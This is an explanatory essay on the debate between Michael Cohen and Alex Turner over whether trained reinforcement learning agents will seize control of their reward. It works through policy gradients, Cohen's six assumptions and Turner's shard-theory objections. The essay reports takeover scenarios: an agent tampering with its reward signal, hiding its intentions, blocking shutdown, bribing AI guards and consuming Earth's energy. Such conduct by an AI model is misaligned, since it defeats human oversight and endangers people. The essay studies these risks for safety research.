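# Michael K. Cohen and Alex Turner on whether trained AI agents will seize control of their reward

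## What is reward tampering, and what is the disagreement about?

Reward tampering is a way that an artificial intelligence system that learns from feedback could fail. The system receives a number, called its reward, that its designers intend to measure how well it does their task. It tampers with the reward if it gains control of the process that produces or delivers that number, instead of doing the task as intended. Some writers call this wireheading.

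Michael K. Cohen and Alex Turner, who both work on AI safety, disagree about how likely reward tampering is in very capable systems. Cohen expects it unless designers take special steps to prevent it, while Turner thinks it is unlikely unless someone can explain specifically how training would cause it. Both are discussing reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from reward, and much of their disagreement depends on details of how it works.

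### Reinforcement learning

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes a reinforcement learner as a program, called an agent, that outputs actions and receives observations and rewards in return. It has to learn how its actions lead to later rewards. In supervised learning, the system instead studies examples labeled with the right answer, such as photographs marked "dog" or "not a dog". Instead of right answers, a reinforcement learner gets a number, sometimes long after the action that earned it. Cohen's examples include the Go-playing program AlphaGo, though he has some reservations about calling it a reinforcement learner, and the chatbot ChatGPT, which learned both to predict human text and to produce text that would earn a high rating.

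The policy is the trained system that chooses actions. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. The training algorithm is a separate procedure that runs the policy, records its actions and the rewards that followed, and changes the weights. In many setups only the training algorithm receives the reward, so the policy never observes it as an input. After training, the designers can run the policy without the training algorithm or any reward.

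### What one update does

Policy gradient methods are a family of training algorithms that make actions more likely when high reward followed them. Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's weights and $\pi_\theta(A \mid S)$ for the probability that the policy takes action $A$ in situation $S$. After the agent takes $A$ and receives reward $R$, the basic update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A \mid S).$$

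The last term is the direction to move the weights to make the action just taken more likely. The reward determines how far to move, and the learning rate, $\alpha$, scales every update. In tasks with many steps, $R$ is the total reward that came after the action. The formula does not include the rewards that other actions would have earned.

Take a cleaning robot that can do three things: collect a piece of trash, wait, or press its own reward button. Normally a person presses the button once for each piece of trash, so collecting trash pays 1 and waiting pays 0. Pressing the button itself would pay 10, because the robot could press it ten times in the time it takes to pick something up. Each action $a$ has a score $H(a)$, and the policy turns scores into probabilities by taking $e^{H(a)}$ for each action and dividing by the total. All scores start at zero, so each action starts with probability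 1/3. For a policy this simple, the update becomes

$$H(a) \leftarrow H(a) + \alpha \, R \, \big(\mathbf{1}[a = A] - \pi(a)\big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a = A]$ is 1 for the action the robot took and 0 for the other two. Suppose the robot happens to collect trash first, and the learning rate is 1.

| Action | Reward if taken | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
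| Collect trash | 1 | 0.33 | +2/3 | 0.58 |
| Wait | 0 | 0.33 | −1/3 | 0.21 |
| Press the button | 10 | 0.33 | −1/3 | 0.21 |

The robot is now less likely to press the button, although pressing it would have given ten times as much reward as collecting trash. The score for pressing the button fell by exactly as much as the score for waiting, which gives no reward, because the robot has tried neither. If the robot collects trash a second time, the probability of collecting trash rises to 0.72 and the probability of pressing the button falls to 0.14.

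If the robot instead presses the button on its second try, which it has a 21% chance of doing, it gets a reward of 10, and that single update raises the button's probability above 0.999. So the same algorithm with the same rewards can produce a robot that collects trash or one that presses its own button, depending on what it happens to try.

The button's reward of 10 still affects the average update. Averaged over the three equally likely first actions, the first update raises the button's score by about 2.1 and lowers the score for trash by about 0.9. That average points in the direction that most steeply increases expected reward, which is what it means mathematically to say that policy gradient methods maximize reward. But each robot has only one training history, so the button influences its training only if the robot presses it.

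The example is illustrative. In practice, engineers use far smaller learning rates and usually subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward to date, so that only better-than-usual results make an action more likely. In a neural network, actions also share weights, so an update that favours one action can shift the probabilities of others in ways that depend on what the network has already learned.

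### Learning a model and planning with it

The robot above learns which actions to take directly from past reward, and researchers call methods of this kind model-free. Model-based methods instead use a model of the environment, which OpenAI's *Part 2: Kinds of RL Algorithms*, a 2018 introduction to the field, defines as a function that predicts the next state and the reward that comes with it. An agent with such a model can plan by predicting the results of each available choice and comparing them before it acts.

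Suppose the cleaning robot has a learned model and has watched a person press the button many times. The model has learned that each press yields a reward of 1, so it predicts a reward of 10 for ten presses. It predicts 1 for collecting trash and 0 for waiting. A planner that takes whichever action has the highest predicted reward will press the button at its first opportunity, without ever having tried it. Keeping the policy gradient robot away from the button during training would have kept the reward of 10 out of its updates. The same precaution doesn't work on the planner, because it can infer the reward for pressing the button without having pressed it.

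It would press the button even if the prediction were wrong. OpenAI lists this problem as the main difficulty with learned models. An agent can exploit errors in its model, so that it performs well in the model but badly in the real world.

The planner presses the button because its programmers gave it the rule "take the action with the highest predicted reward". Nobody wrote such a rule into the policy gradient robot, though training might or might not produce something equivalent in a large network. Real systems mix the two approaches. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, searches ahead with a model and then trains its policy to imitate the results. Other designs put a planner inside the policy and train the whole policy with a model-free algorithm, so that it learns when to rely on its plans.

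### Two meanings of "maximizes reward"

People often say that a reinforcement learning agent maximizes reward. In a general-audience article that The Decoder republished in 2022, Cohen and Marcus Hutter wrote that the method "lets the software figure out how to maximise the reward". This description can mean two things.

"Maximizing reward" can describe the training process, in which the algorithm keeps changing the weights in directions that, on average, lead to more reward. This is close to a mathematical fact about policy gradient methods. The phrase can also describe the aim of the trained policy, which would then choose its actions because they lead to reward. That is a claim about what training has produced, and the update formula alone isn't enough to establish whether it is true.

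Two robots could both put trash in the bin throughout training but have learned different things. One has learned to recognize trash and carry it to the bin. The other has learned to predict what will bring reward and do that, which in training always meant carrying trash to the bin. Because they took the same actions and received the same rewards, nobody could use the training record to tell which robot was which. The difference would show only in a situation where putting trash in the bin and getting reward could happen separately.

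In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. His example is a choice between receiving the reward for pizza without eating any and eating the pizza without receiving the reward. Because the definition concerns only the agent's choices, an agent can meet it without explicitly representing reward.

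### What counts as tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest definition of reward tampering. The reward process is the system that produces the agent's reward. It usually includes a computer program that calculates the reward, some means of giving that program information about the world, and often a way for people to correct the program later. The observed reward is the number the agent actually receives from this process, and the intended reward is the number that would encourage the task the designers have in mind. An agent tampers when it inappropriately influences the reward process, which weakens or breaks the link between the observed reward and the task.

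An agent could change the program that calculates the reward, or the feedback that people use to train that program. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could in principle use it to set the score directly. Everitt and colleagues also cite a 1954 experiment in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their own brains through an electrode. The rats kept pressing it and neglected to eat and sleep. An agent could instead corrupt the information that reaches the program, for example by holding a picture of a clean floor in front of the camera that checks the floor.

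The definition excludes exploiting a badly written reward. Suppose the designers reward a cleaning robot for every item that enters the bin, and the robot learns to tip the bin out and fill it again. The counter works properly and nobody has interfered with it, but the designers chose the wrong thing to count. In a well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game collected bonus items instead of finishing the race. Researchers call this specification gaming. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen objects to using that term for the problem that concerns him, because it suggests that choosing the reward more carefully would be enough. His worry applies even to a reward that measures exactly the right thing, because some physical system still has to deliver the number to the agent.

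In practice, it is sometimes hard to tell whether a system is tampering with its reward. Some people have conjectured that social media algorithms alter their users' moods to collect more "likes". If the algorithms do this and their task is to offer useful content, Everitt and colleagues would count it as tampering by systems already in use, because the users' reactions are part of the reward process.

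### The two positions

Cohen was a doctoral student at Oxford when he gave the interview, about to join Stuart Russell's group at the University of California, Berkeley. He wrote *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* with Hutter and Michael Osborne, and it appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2022. He argues that, under six assumptions about the agent and its surroundings, a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner will find out which physical process determines its reward and take control of that process. He thinks the consequences could be very bad. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and his co-authors conclude that such an agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave none for growing food.

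Turner wrote his doctoral thesis on the theory of reinforcement learning and says that he, too, used to believe that trained agents aim at reward. In his 2022 essay, he argues that reward strengthens whatever ways of thinking and acting led to it, and that deep reinforcement learning agents therefore "will not come to intrinsically and primarily value their reward signal". In September 2023 he added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, so the planner with the learned model is outside its stated scope.

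Turner's conversations with the researcher Quintin Pope led to the essay. Both are associated with shard theory, the view that training produces many separate motivations, each active in the kinds of situation that reinforced it. In a remark Turner quotes, Pope suggests that an advanced agent would probably want control of its reward button so that nobody could use it to change the agent's values. If he is right, someone who saw a robot seize the button could not tell from that alone whether it wanted the reward.

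Both sides build on earlier work. Everitt and colleagues asked which designs would leave an agent with no incentive to tamper, and they defined a reinforcement learning agent as any agent that optimizes a reward signal. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, considered the case where training produces a system that is itself an optimizer. It distinguished whether the training process has the right objective from whether the learned system shares that objective. A co-author of that paper commented under Turner's essay that the paper already contained Turner's basic point. Turner replied that the paper still describes the reward function as an objective, which he thinks a reward function need not be.

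## Why does Cohen expect a capable learner to seize the source of its reward?

Cohen's argument concerns agents that plan with a learned model. The cleaning robot that planned this way had watched people press its reward button, so it already knew where its reward came from. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an agent that has to work this out. Its designers send a large reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory, and the agent has to infer what that something is. It may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied them, and according to the paper "no observation can refute that".

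### The box and the camera

Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. Cohen stipulates that the box is always right, to set aside the separate problem of measuring what people want. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits from the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The designers hope the agent will learn which actions raise the number, and so make the world better.

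Two hypotheses about the reward fit everything the agent has seen. In the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box, while in the proximal model it equals the number the camera records. Cohen explains in the Hear This Idea interview that the names refer to distance from the agent's computation, and that there are many proximal models. In another proximal model, the reward equals the number sent down the wire from the camera. The figures below are illustrative.

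| Situation | Number on the box | Number the camera sees | Distal model predicts | Proximal model predicts | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Better day | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A paper marked "1" hides the box | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

For an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the odds between the two models after seeing some data are

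$$\frac{P(\text{proximal} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{distal} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{proximal})}{P(\text{distal})} \times \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{proximal})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{distal})}.$$

As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both models give the data the same probability. The last fraction is 1, so the odds stay where they started, however long training goes on. One trial with a piece of paper between the box and the camera would be enough to refute the distal model. No such trial could refute the proximal model in favour of the distal one, because the number on the box reaches the agent only through the camera.

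An interviewer asked whether the designers could hold up the paper themselves during training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that they would need a signal for this, such as a button that means "ignore this reward". All the data would then again fit a slightly longer proximal model, in which the reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. Cohen is interested in whether designers could add enough such complications that the agent never takes the proximal model seriously.

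Replacing reward with another kind of feedback doesn't remove the ambiguity. In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent watches what people do, infers their goals, and pursues them. But because it learns of their actions through a machine, it could infer either that people were acting for the ordinary consequences of their actions or that the goal was to get human-like actions recorded on the machine.

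### Why the agent would run the test

Cohen's argument has six assumptions, which he defends one by one in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* ("X-risk" means existential risk). The first four are meant to show only that the agent would hold up the paper.

Assumption 1 is that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does, including hypotheses about where reward comes from. Without this ability, the proximal model might never occur to the agent. Cohen argues that difficult tasks require it. He finds it hard to imagine an agent outperforming a human therapist unless it is at least as good at guessing the causes of a patient's depression. He also imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each, and has to use its early attempts at each game to find out what earns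 reward if it is to do well. Turner's objection that policies need not pursue reward applies mainly to this assumption.

Assumption 2 is that the agent understands what it would gain and lose by learning, and acts rationally on that basis. If one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other and only the next five rewards matter, testing them would waste time. The agent should test them if they are comparably plausible, testing takes little effort, and it has a long future ahead. Cohen doesn't think every advanced agent must reason this way, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that do.

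Assumption 3 is that the agent has no large inductive bias against the proximal model. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to favour some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well. This matters a lot here because ordinary experience never shifts the odds between the two models. The agent only has to give the proximal model a non-negligible probability. Cohen expects this because he thinks an agent doing useful work in the real world has to understand computers and cameras anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity to what it already believes. He also thinks that an agent that dismissed this reasonable hypothesis without evidence would probably dismiss others too, which would make it less competent.

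Assumption 4 is that the agent gives up little by running the test, whichever model is true. Cohen points out that to say an agent must give up a lot to get something is to claim that there is no easier way to get it, which is hard to defend when the agent is very inventive.

### What one experiment is worth

An illustrative calculation shows how these assumptions work together. Suppose the agent gives the proximal model a probability of 0.1. Ordinary work earns 0.6 a step under either model. If the proximal model is true, the agent could seize the signal and earn 1 a step instead. A conclusive test takes one step, during which the agent earns nothing, so it costs 0.6. If the test supports the distal model, the agent goes back to work. Over $N$ later steps, the expected gain from testing is

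$$0.1 \times (1 - 0.6) \times N = 0.04N.$$

Over 1,000 steps, the agent would gain 40 from testing and lose 0.6. Over two steps it would gain only 0.08, so a short-sighted agent does not test. The break-even point is 15 steps.

This result depends heavily on Assumptions 3 and 4. If the agent's inductive bias put the probability of the proximal model at one in a billion, the test would be worthwhile only over more than 1.5 billion steps. Or suppose that people might notice the test and switch the agent off for good. Over the original 1,000 steps, an agent that never tests expects a total reward of 600.6, counting the step it didn't spend on testing. An agent that tests without getting caught expects 640. Testing is then worthwhile only if the chance of a shutdown is below about 6%, even though the test takes just one step.

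The calculation also assumes that the agent can seize the signal at once and keep it. The last two assumptions concern whether it can.

### From one signal to the world's energy

An agent that has refuted the distal model will plan to maximize the number its camera sees. It could do that for a while by leaving the paper in place, or by overwriting the memory cell that holds its reward. Cohen's interviewers asked why it wouldn't settle for one of these easy options. He answered that people would notice and turn it off, so an agent that cares about long-term reward would do better to first make sure that nobody can interfere.

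*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Cohen wrote with Yoshua Bengio and others, adds that such an agent would have to hide its intentions until it had a workable plan for taking control. Good behaviour up to that point would therefore be weak evidence that the agent was safe.

Assumption 5 is that some sequence of actions would give the agent lasting control. Cohen's general principle is that an achievement is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough choice of actions if nobody can conceive of a theoretical argument that rules it out. He thinks the ability to produce text may give an agent enough choice, since it could trick or persuade someone into running a program for it.

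Assumption 6 is that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one at any game that can be won. Here the weaker players are people, and the game is control of infrastructure and energy. Cohen doesn't expect recruiting other AI systems as guards to help. If the guards are also reinforcement learners that would seize their own rewards if they could, the most capable agent can offer to set all their rewards to the maximum permanently, and people can't offer them anything better.

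The agent would need so much energy to protect its reward. Once it receives the maximum reward at every step, it can only improve the probability that this continues. Cohen's example is an agent that is already almost certain of maximal reward for the next million years. If it can cut the chance of failure from one in a million to one in ten million, it will do so, because nothing in its objective counts the energy spent as a loss. In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter list asteroids, cosmic rays and "meddling humans" among the things that could damage the camera. More energy always provides a little more protection against them, so the agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth. Cohen restated the argument on a podcast from the Center for AI Policy and described human extinction as a likely side effect.

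This conclusion depends on the agent having very long-term aims and no reason to economize. It also depends on the proximal model. An agent that was certain of the distal model might also seize power, to make sure things went well. But it would then use that power to raise the number on the box, which by stipulation measures how good the world is.

### Designs that break an assumption

Cohen encourages researchers to look for designs that violate one of his assumptions, and he has worked on several himself. A program that has only ever played chess may be an exception without any special design. It could explain its rewards with a model in which the world is a chessboard and winning brings reward. The proximal alternative has to describe the Earth, a computer simulating the game, and a memory cell that records who won. Cohen thinks the program would probably have a huge bias against that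 alternative, contrary to Assumption 3, and would never make a move to test it. He doubts that this will protect people for long, because most valuable work involves dealing with the real world.

Another option is myopia, or giving the agent a short horizon. As the two-step case above shows, this undermines Assumption 4 because the test uses up too much of the time the agent cares about. Cohen finds it hard to imagine that an agent would take over the world if it optimized only the next hour's reward. But he warns that if the agent could break the clock within an hour and a half, and so keep its hour from ever ending, designers would have to ask how long breaking the clock takes rather than how long a takeover takes.

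Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, combine a short horizon with a sealed room. A human operator sits inside with the computer, reads the agent's text and gives it rewards. The episode ends when the operator opens the door to leave. The agent maximizes only the current episode's reward and can't affect the outside world until that reward has been given, so power outside is of no use to it. This removes the successful plan that Assumption 5 requires. The agent could still manipulate the operator into giving undeserved rewards, but it would gain nothing by sending the operator out to act on its behalf. The algorithm needs far too much computation to run as written, and any practical version would be inconvenient because its output would be useful only if the operator understood it.

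Pessimism targets Assumption 2. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that takes its most probable models of the world until together they cover a set fraction $\beta$ of its beliefs, such as 95%. It then follows the policy

$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V^\pi_\nu,$$

where $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is that set of models and $V^\pi_\nu$ is the future reward that policy $\pi$ can expect if model $\nu$ is true. In other words, it picks the policy with the best worst case. In the 1,000-step example, the worst case for testing is that the distal model is true, which leaves the agent with 600 instead of 600.6. So the pessimistic agent does not test, even though testing has a much higher expected reward.

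An agent this cautious would rarely try anything new, so it sometimes defers to a mentor, who may be a human. Cohen and Hutter proved that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability that it asks for help falls towards zero. With enough pessimism, it is also very unlikely ever to cause certain kinds of event that have never happened before, even ones its designers didn't think to specify. As with the sealed room, the idealized algorithm is intractable.

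Cohen would prefer developers to stick to imitation learning. An imitation learner predicts what a person would do and does that. It doesn't plan to maximize a reward, so the argument doesn't apply to it. No human has ever taken over the world, and Cohen reasons that a good imitator wouldn't either. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns, however, that a system trained on text from a wide range of people may pick up malicious behaviour and a drive for self-preservation, and that with speed and software tools it may become more capable than the people it imitates.

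Quantilizers are a compromise between imitation and maximization. They imitate a person's better actions, for example by sampling only from the top tenth of what that person might do, as ranked by reward. Cohen thinks they could also avoid Assumption 2, but he sees a problem when the underlying imitator is uncertain what a human would do. Suppose it gives a one-in-a-million chance to a plan that no human would follow, because it can't rule the plan out. A quantilizer that samples only from the best trillionth of outcomes could then choose that plan freely.

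In an appendix to his essay, Cohen describes a case he says he should have included in the paper. If an agent stops receiving rewards and knows it, no test can tell the two models apart, and Assumption 4 fails. A rational agent would then try to satisfy both models at once. In the box example, it would put a 1 in front of the camera and guard it, but would also devote vast resources to improving the world. Designers often run trained policies without any reward, so this exception could matter in practice. Cohen responds that continual learning will make advanced agents much more useful, and he doesn't expect many developers to give that up without a good reason.

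### Cohen's odds that the assumptions fail

Cohen wrote the essay for a prize competition on the probability that AI ever causes an existential catastrophe, given that developers deploy human-level AI by 2070. He argues that this probability is above 35%. His figures are deliberately optimistic, and he warns readers not to assume they are close to what he believes.

The figures for the six assumptions apply to a world where at least ten groups run extremely advanced agents without trying to avoid the assumptions. Each figure is the chance that the corresponding assumption fails for at least a certain share of those groups' agents.

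| Assumption | Optimistic chance that it fails, and for what share of agents |
|---|---|
| 1. Human-level hypotheses | 10% for at least 5% of agents |
| 2. Rational choices about learning | 40% for at least 40%; 10% for at least 80%; 5% for at least 90% |
| 3. No large bias against the proximal model | 25% for at least 35%; 10% for at least 75%; 3% for at least 90% |
| 4. Cheap experiments | 30% for at least 30%; 10% for at least 70%; 3% for at least 90% |
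| 5. A successful plan exists | 15% for at least 10% |
| 6. Victory over weaker opponents | 5% for at least 1% |

Cohen gives a 40% chance that Assumption 2 fails for a substantial minority of agents, but only a 5% chance that it fails for nearly all of them. Even the second outcome wouldn't ensure safety, because a single agent that satisfies all six assumptions could cause the catastrophe. He gives a 10% chance that every one of these agents violates at least one assumption.

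To that he adds 20% for laws that governments successfully enforce, 28% for a small group that stops everyone else from deploying dangerous systems, and 3% for a world in which fewer than ten groups are so careless. The total is a 61% chance of survival, which leaves 39% for catastrophe. This is the highest total the figures allow, because adding them assumes that the routes to survival never overlap.

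These numbers are Cohen's judgments, not measurements. The 10% for Assumption 1 is especially contentious. Someone who thinks capable agents usually won't try to maximize reward would put it far higher and would expect many more agents to fall outside the argument.

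## Why does Turner think trained policies need not pursue reward, and how did Cohen reply?

Turner thinks a trained agent may have no particular interest in reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that the word "reward" misleads people because it suggests something pleasant that any agent would want. He proposes calling it a "cognition-updater", since it changes the network during training. Cohen gives only a 10% chance that Assumption 1 fails and that not even a few advanced agents will try to work out where reward comes from.

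Suppose a robot trained to put away trash learns that a button triggers these updates. If it presses the button, the update will make it more likely to press the button again. Turner asks why a robot with that training would want this.

### What reward reinforces

Turner's main example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain. Credit assignment, the process that links a reward to what led to it, then makes the responsible thoughts and decisions more likely in similar situations. These might include "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to hang out with my friends", which aren't about reward. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, that thought would grow stronger too. Turner accepts that this can lead to wireheading, but most directly in someone who already acts for the sake of reward.

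Turner compares the idea that an agent would start thinking about reward early in training to the idea that the robot, trained to put away trash in a blue room, would learn to do so in order to make the wall blue. He thinks both ideas need a specific explanation. The comparison isn't quite even, because wall colour stops predicting reward when the robot moves to a green room, while an accurate expectation of reward is useful in every room. Turner grants a similar point later in the essay. If an agent trains on tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets, each task reinforces its own skills, but all of them might reinforce thinking about reward. He replies that such training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the tasks.

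In the original essay, Turner wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he withdrew this as a general claim about policy gradient methods. In the revised version, he writes that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. This weakens the pizza story somewhat, because an update can make an action more likely without strengthening the thoughts that produced it. Turner still expects networks to learn most easily in terms of concepts they already have. For example, an animal that runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can easily learn to run from large furry animals. He says he isn't certain that such English descriptions fit what happens inside a network.

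Turner also thinks of reward as a reinforcement schedule, not as an expression of how good an outcome is. He advises researchers to stop looking for a reward that would be safe to maximize and to ask what kind of thinking a given schedule would produce. Cohen also thinks that a perfect reward wouldn't solve the problem, but his reason is that he expects the agent to pursue the signal that delivers the reward, while Turner doubts that the agent will maximize reward at all.

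### Does selecting for reward produce agents that want it?

Turner argues that although training favours policies that get a lot of reward, it doesn't favour policies that want reward over policies that want something that goes along with it. Suppose an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. An agent that wants reward, one that wants to reach the goal and one that wants to reach red things will all behave the same way and earn the same reward, so training won't favour any of them over the others.

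Cohen's example of the box and camera has the same structure, since ordinary experience never shifts the odds between the distal and proximal models. But Cohen imagines an agent that has a reason to test the models because it is unsure which one describes its goal. Turner imagines an agent that training has already given a goal, such as putting away trash, so it doesn't need to find out what its goal is.

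Turner's reply is weaker when reward during training doesn't always match how well the task was done. Suppose the people grading the robot predictably misjudge 5 of every 100 rooms. A robot that simply cleans would earn reward in 95 rooms, while one that predicts the graders' verdicts and acts on them could earn it in all 100. Training would therefore favour acting on predicted verdicts, provided the robot tried this at least occasionally.

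Turner's second reply is that selecting for something doesn't guarantee an agent that pursues it, and he gives evolution as a counterexample. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, how well an organism spreads its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives), yet it produced people who mostly don't aim at that. The example doesn't show that reward-seeking AI is unlikely, and Turner uses it only to argue that selection isn't enough on its own.

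When the hosts of Hear This Idea put the evolution analogy to Cohen, he said that evolution is slow and hasn't finished, and that he would expect more people to explicitly maximize their fitness after many more generations. He expects future training algorithms to discard policies that fall short much faster. They could also train policies on situations that haven't happened yet. Evolution can only test traits in real lives, and sperm banks are too recent for it to have adapted people to them. An algorithm with a learned model of the world could simulate a world with sperm banks, find that the old drives no longer maximize fitness there, and train the policy on that case in advance. This advantage over evolution is real, but it holds only for algorithms that train on simulated situations, and the policy gradient robot learned only from what it had tried.

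There is also a mathematical version of the selection argument. Convergence theorems prove that, under certain conditions, an algorithm will find a policy that gets the most reward possible. Turner's example is value iteration, which keeps a table of how much future reward each state $s$ can lead to and repeatedly applies the update

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') \,\big],$$

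where $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for action $a$, $s'$ is the state it leads to, and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a drug on the other side of the world gives a reward of 100 and is ten steps away. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it is worth about 35 today. Staying at home for a reward of 1 a step is worth at most 10. After enough updates, the agent sets off to get the drug.

Turner points out that real training need not make a policy pursue reward. The theorems assume that the algorithm takes every state into account, and an AI that explored the real world by trying every action would soon destroy itself. This is a good reply for an agent that learns only by trial and error. But value iteration works from a known model, and an agent that plans with a learned model can predict a large reward it has never received.

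### Why an agent might leave the button alone

Turner's arguments so far suggest that an agent might be indifferent to reward, but he also thinks it might have a reason to avoid it. He expects training to give a cleaning robot a motivation to put away trash, which shard theorists would call a "shard", before the robot has any chance to become a reward optimizer. Once the robot understands what the reward button does, it can predict that pressing the button will change what it cares about, which might give it a reason not to press it.

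Suppose the robot expects to put away 1,000 more pieces of trash if it stays as it is, and none if it turns into a robot that presses buttons all day. Pressing the button would mean putting away 1,000 fewer pieces, which is worse by the robot's current values. Turner thinks the same reasoning holds for most goals an agent might have. He thinks it also explains why people usually don't wirehead: they learn to care about things like dogs, and a wireheader would no longer care about them.

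This argument depends on the robot developing its values before it first presses the button. If it hits the button by accident early in training, it has no settled values to protect, and the update will make it more likely to press again. Turner therefore advises keeping the button away until the AI can predict what pressing it would do, just as parents should "keep cocaine out of the crib". This would require designers to control what the agent can reach during training. The robot's concern for trash must also be active when it is standing in front of the button. Turner assumes that this concern would apply broadly, but shard theory itself implies that some motivations are active only in certain situations. Finally, training must still be running. If the designers have switched it off, pressing the button won't change the robot's values, so the robot has no need to avoid it, though it has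 no obvious reason to press it either.

A robot that wants to keep its values has a reason not to press the button. Pope's remark implies that it also has a reason to stop anyone else from pressing it, which Pope describes as power-seeking rather than reward-seeking. So Turner's argument doesn't show that people would keep control of the button.

The motive would still affect which precautions work. Cohen expects AI guards to betray people if a more capable agent offers them maximum reward forever. Guards that cared about something else would have no reason to accept that offer, though they might accept a different one. A short reward horizon limits an agent that plans for reward, but may do little to limit one that wants the world free of trash.

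### What Turner concedes

Turner expects generally intelligent agents to have "secondary, relatively weaker values around reward". He thinks the strongest evidence that an agent can value reward for its own sake is that some people seem to do so strongly and many weakly. He claims that reward-seeking isn't the default outcome. He knew of no detailed account of how training would make it an agent's main motive and invited readers to supply one.

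He also concedes that AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Cohen's co-author Marcus Hutter, would kill people and then wirehead forever unless its reward were something like a constant. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, favours the simpler ones, and chooses actions with the highest expected reward. Turner considers AIXI's behaviour irrelevant in practice because he knows of no real training process that approaches AIXI as it improves. Cohen's argument about the box and camera describes an agent much like AIXI, so much of the dispute is about whether highly capable trained systems will resemble it.

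### The agent that has to learn new games

Cohen's main reply is that an agent can't do some tasks well without deliberately pursuing reward. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, he grants that an agent can get superhuman reward at chess by simply trying to win, if only winning is rewarded. But his video game agent, which plays a series of unfamiliar games, can't know in advance what will count as success. He concludes that this agent has to find out what produces reward and then deliberately do that.

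Cohen had already put this case to his critics on Twitter. One of them, apparently Pope, answered that an agent could do it "the same way humans do it", by starting with expectations about what counts as success in a game and adjusting them. Cohen replied that if reward is the measure of success, finding and doing what causes success is the same as finding and doing what causes reward. He sees no reason why an agent that has found this strategy works in new games wouldn't consider using it elsewhere. He had received no answer when he wrote the essay, and he told readers to regard the matter as settled.

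The question of whether trained policies would pursue reward wasn't settled. A commenter under the essay agreed that an advanced agent would form hypotheses about reward, but denied that it would therefore pursue reward. The commenter imagined a monk who correctly predicts that narcotics would feel more rewarding than any meditation, but refuses them because he knows they would change his goals. Similarly, the commenter argued, an agent could try hard to get a high score because it likes games or is competitive, without ultimately caring about reward.

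Cohen answered that the ultimate motive doesn't matter. If Edward Snowden tried to enter the White House, anyone could predict, without knowing why he wanted to go in, that he would probably be caught and jailed. If an agent uses reward to refine its idea of success and then pursues success, Cohen counts that as deliberately optimizing reward.

We can predict how the agent will play the game without knowing its motive, but we need to know the motive to predict what it will do if it finds a way to edit the score. Someone who enjoys games may study the score closely to learn the rules and still not regard an edited score as a win. Another reply in the thread made this point, saying that such a player doesn't want reward that comes from cheating. The video game case therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Cohen's, which is that a versatile agent must be able to treat reward as evidence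 about what to do. It doesn't show that the agent will want reward itself when reward is no longer good evidence of what to do.

Cohen's reply to this moves the dispute to another of his assumptions. He told Hear This Idea that "it wants to win at chess" and "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" describe the same agent. In his terms, an agent that never considers any other source of reward has an enormous inductive bias towards the distal model, contrary to Assumption 3. He thinks such closed-mindedness would make it less capable. One host described a game where the agent must reach a star that was always on the right during training. Cohen replied that when the star appears on the left, a competent agent should try either going right or going to the star, see whether it gets reward, and adjust. An agent already certain which one it wants will do worse.

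This is persuasive for an agent that is uncertain about its task and still receives reward. But Cohen translates a preference into a belief. The monk has no false beliefs about narcotics, and a robot that cares about trash could predict exactly how much reward the button would bring. Both can refuse without dismissing a reasonable hypothesis. If an agent can want something other than reward without being wrong about the facts, Cohen's argument that dogmatic agents will be less competent doesn't rule out such an agent.

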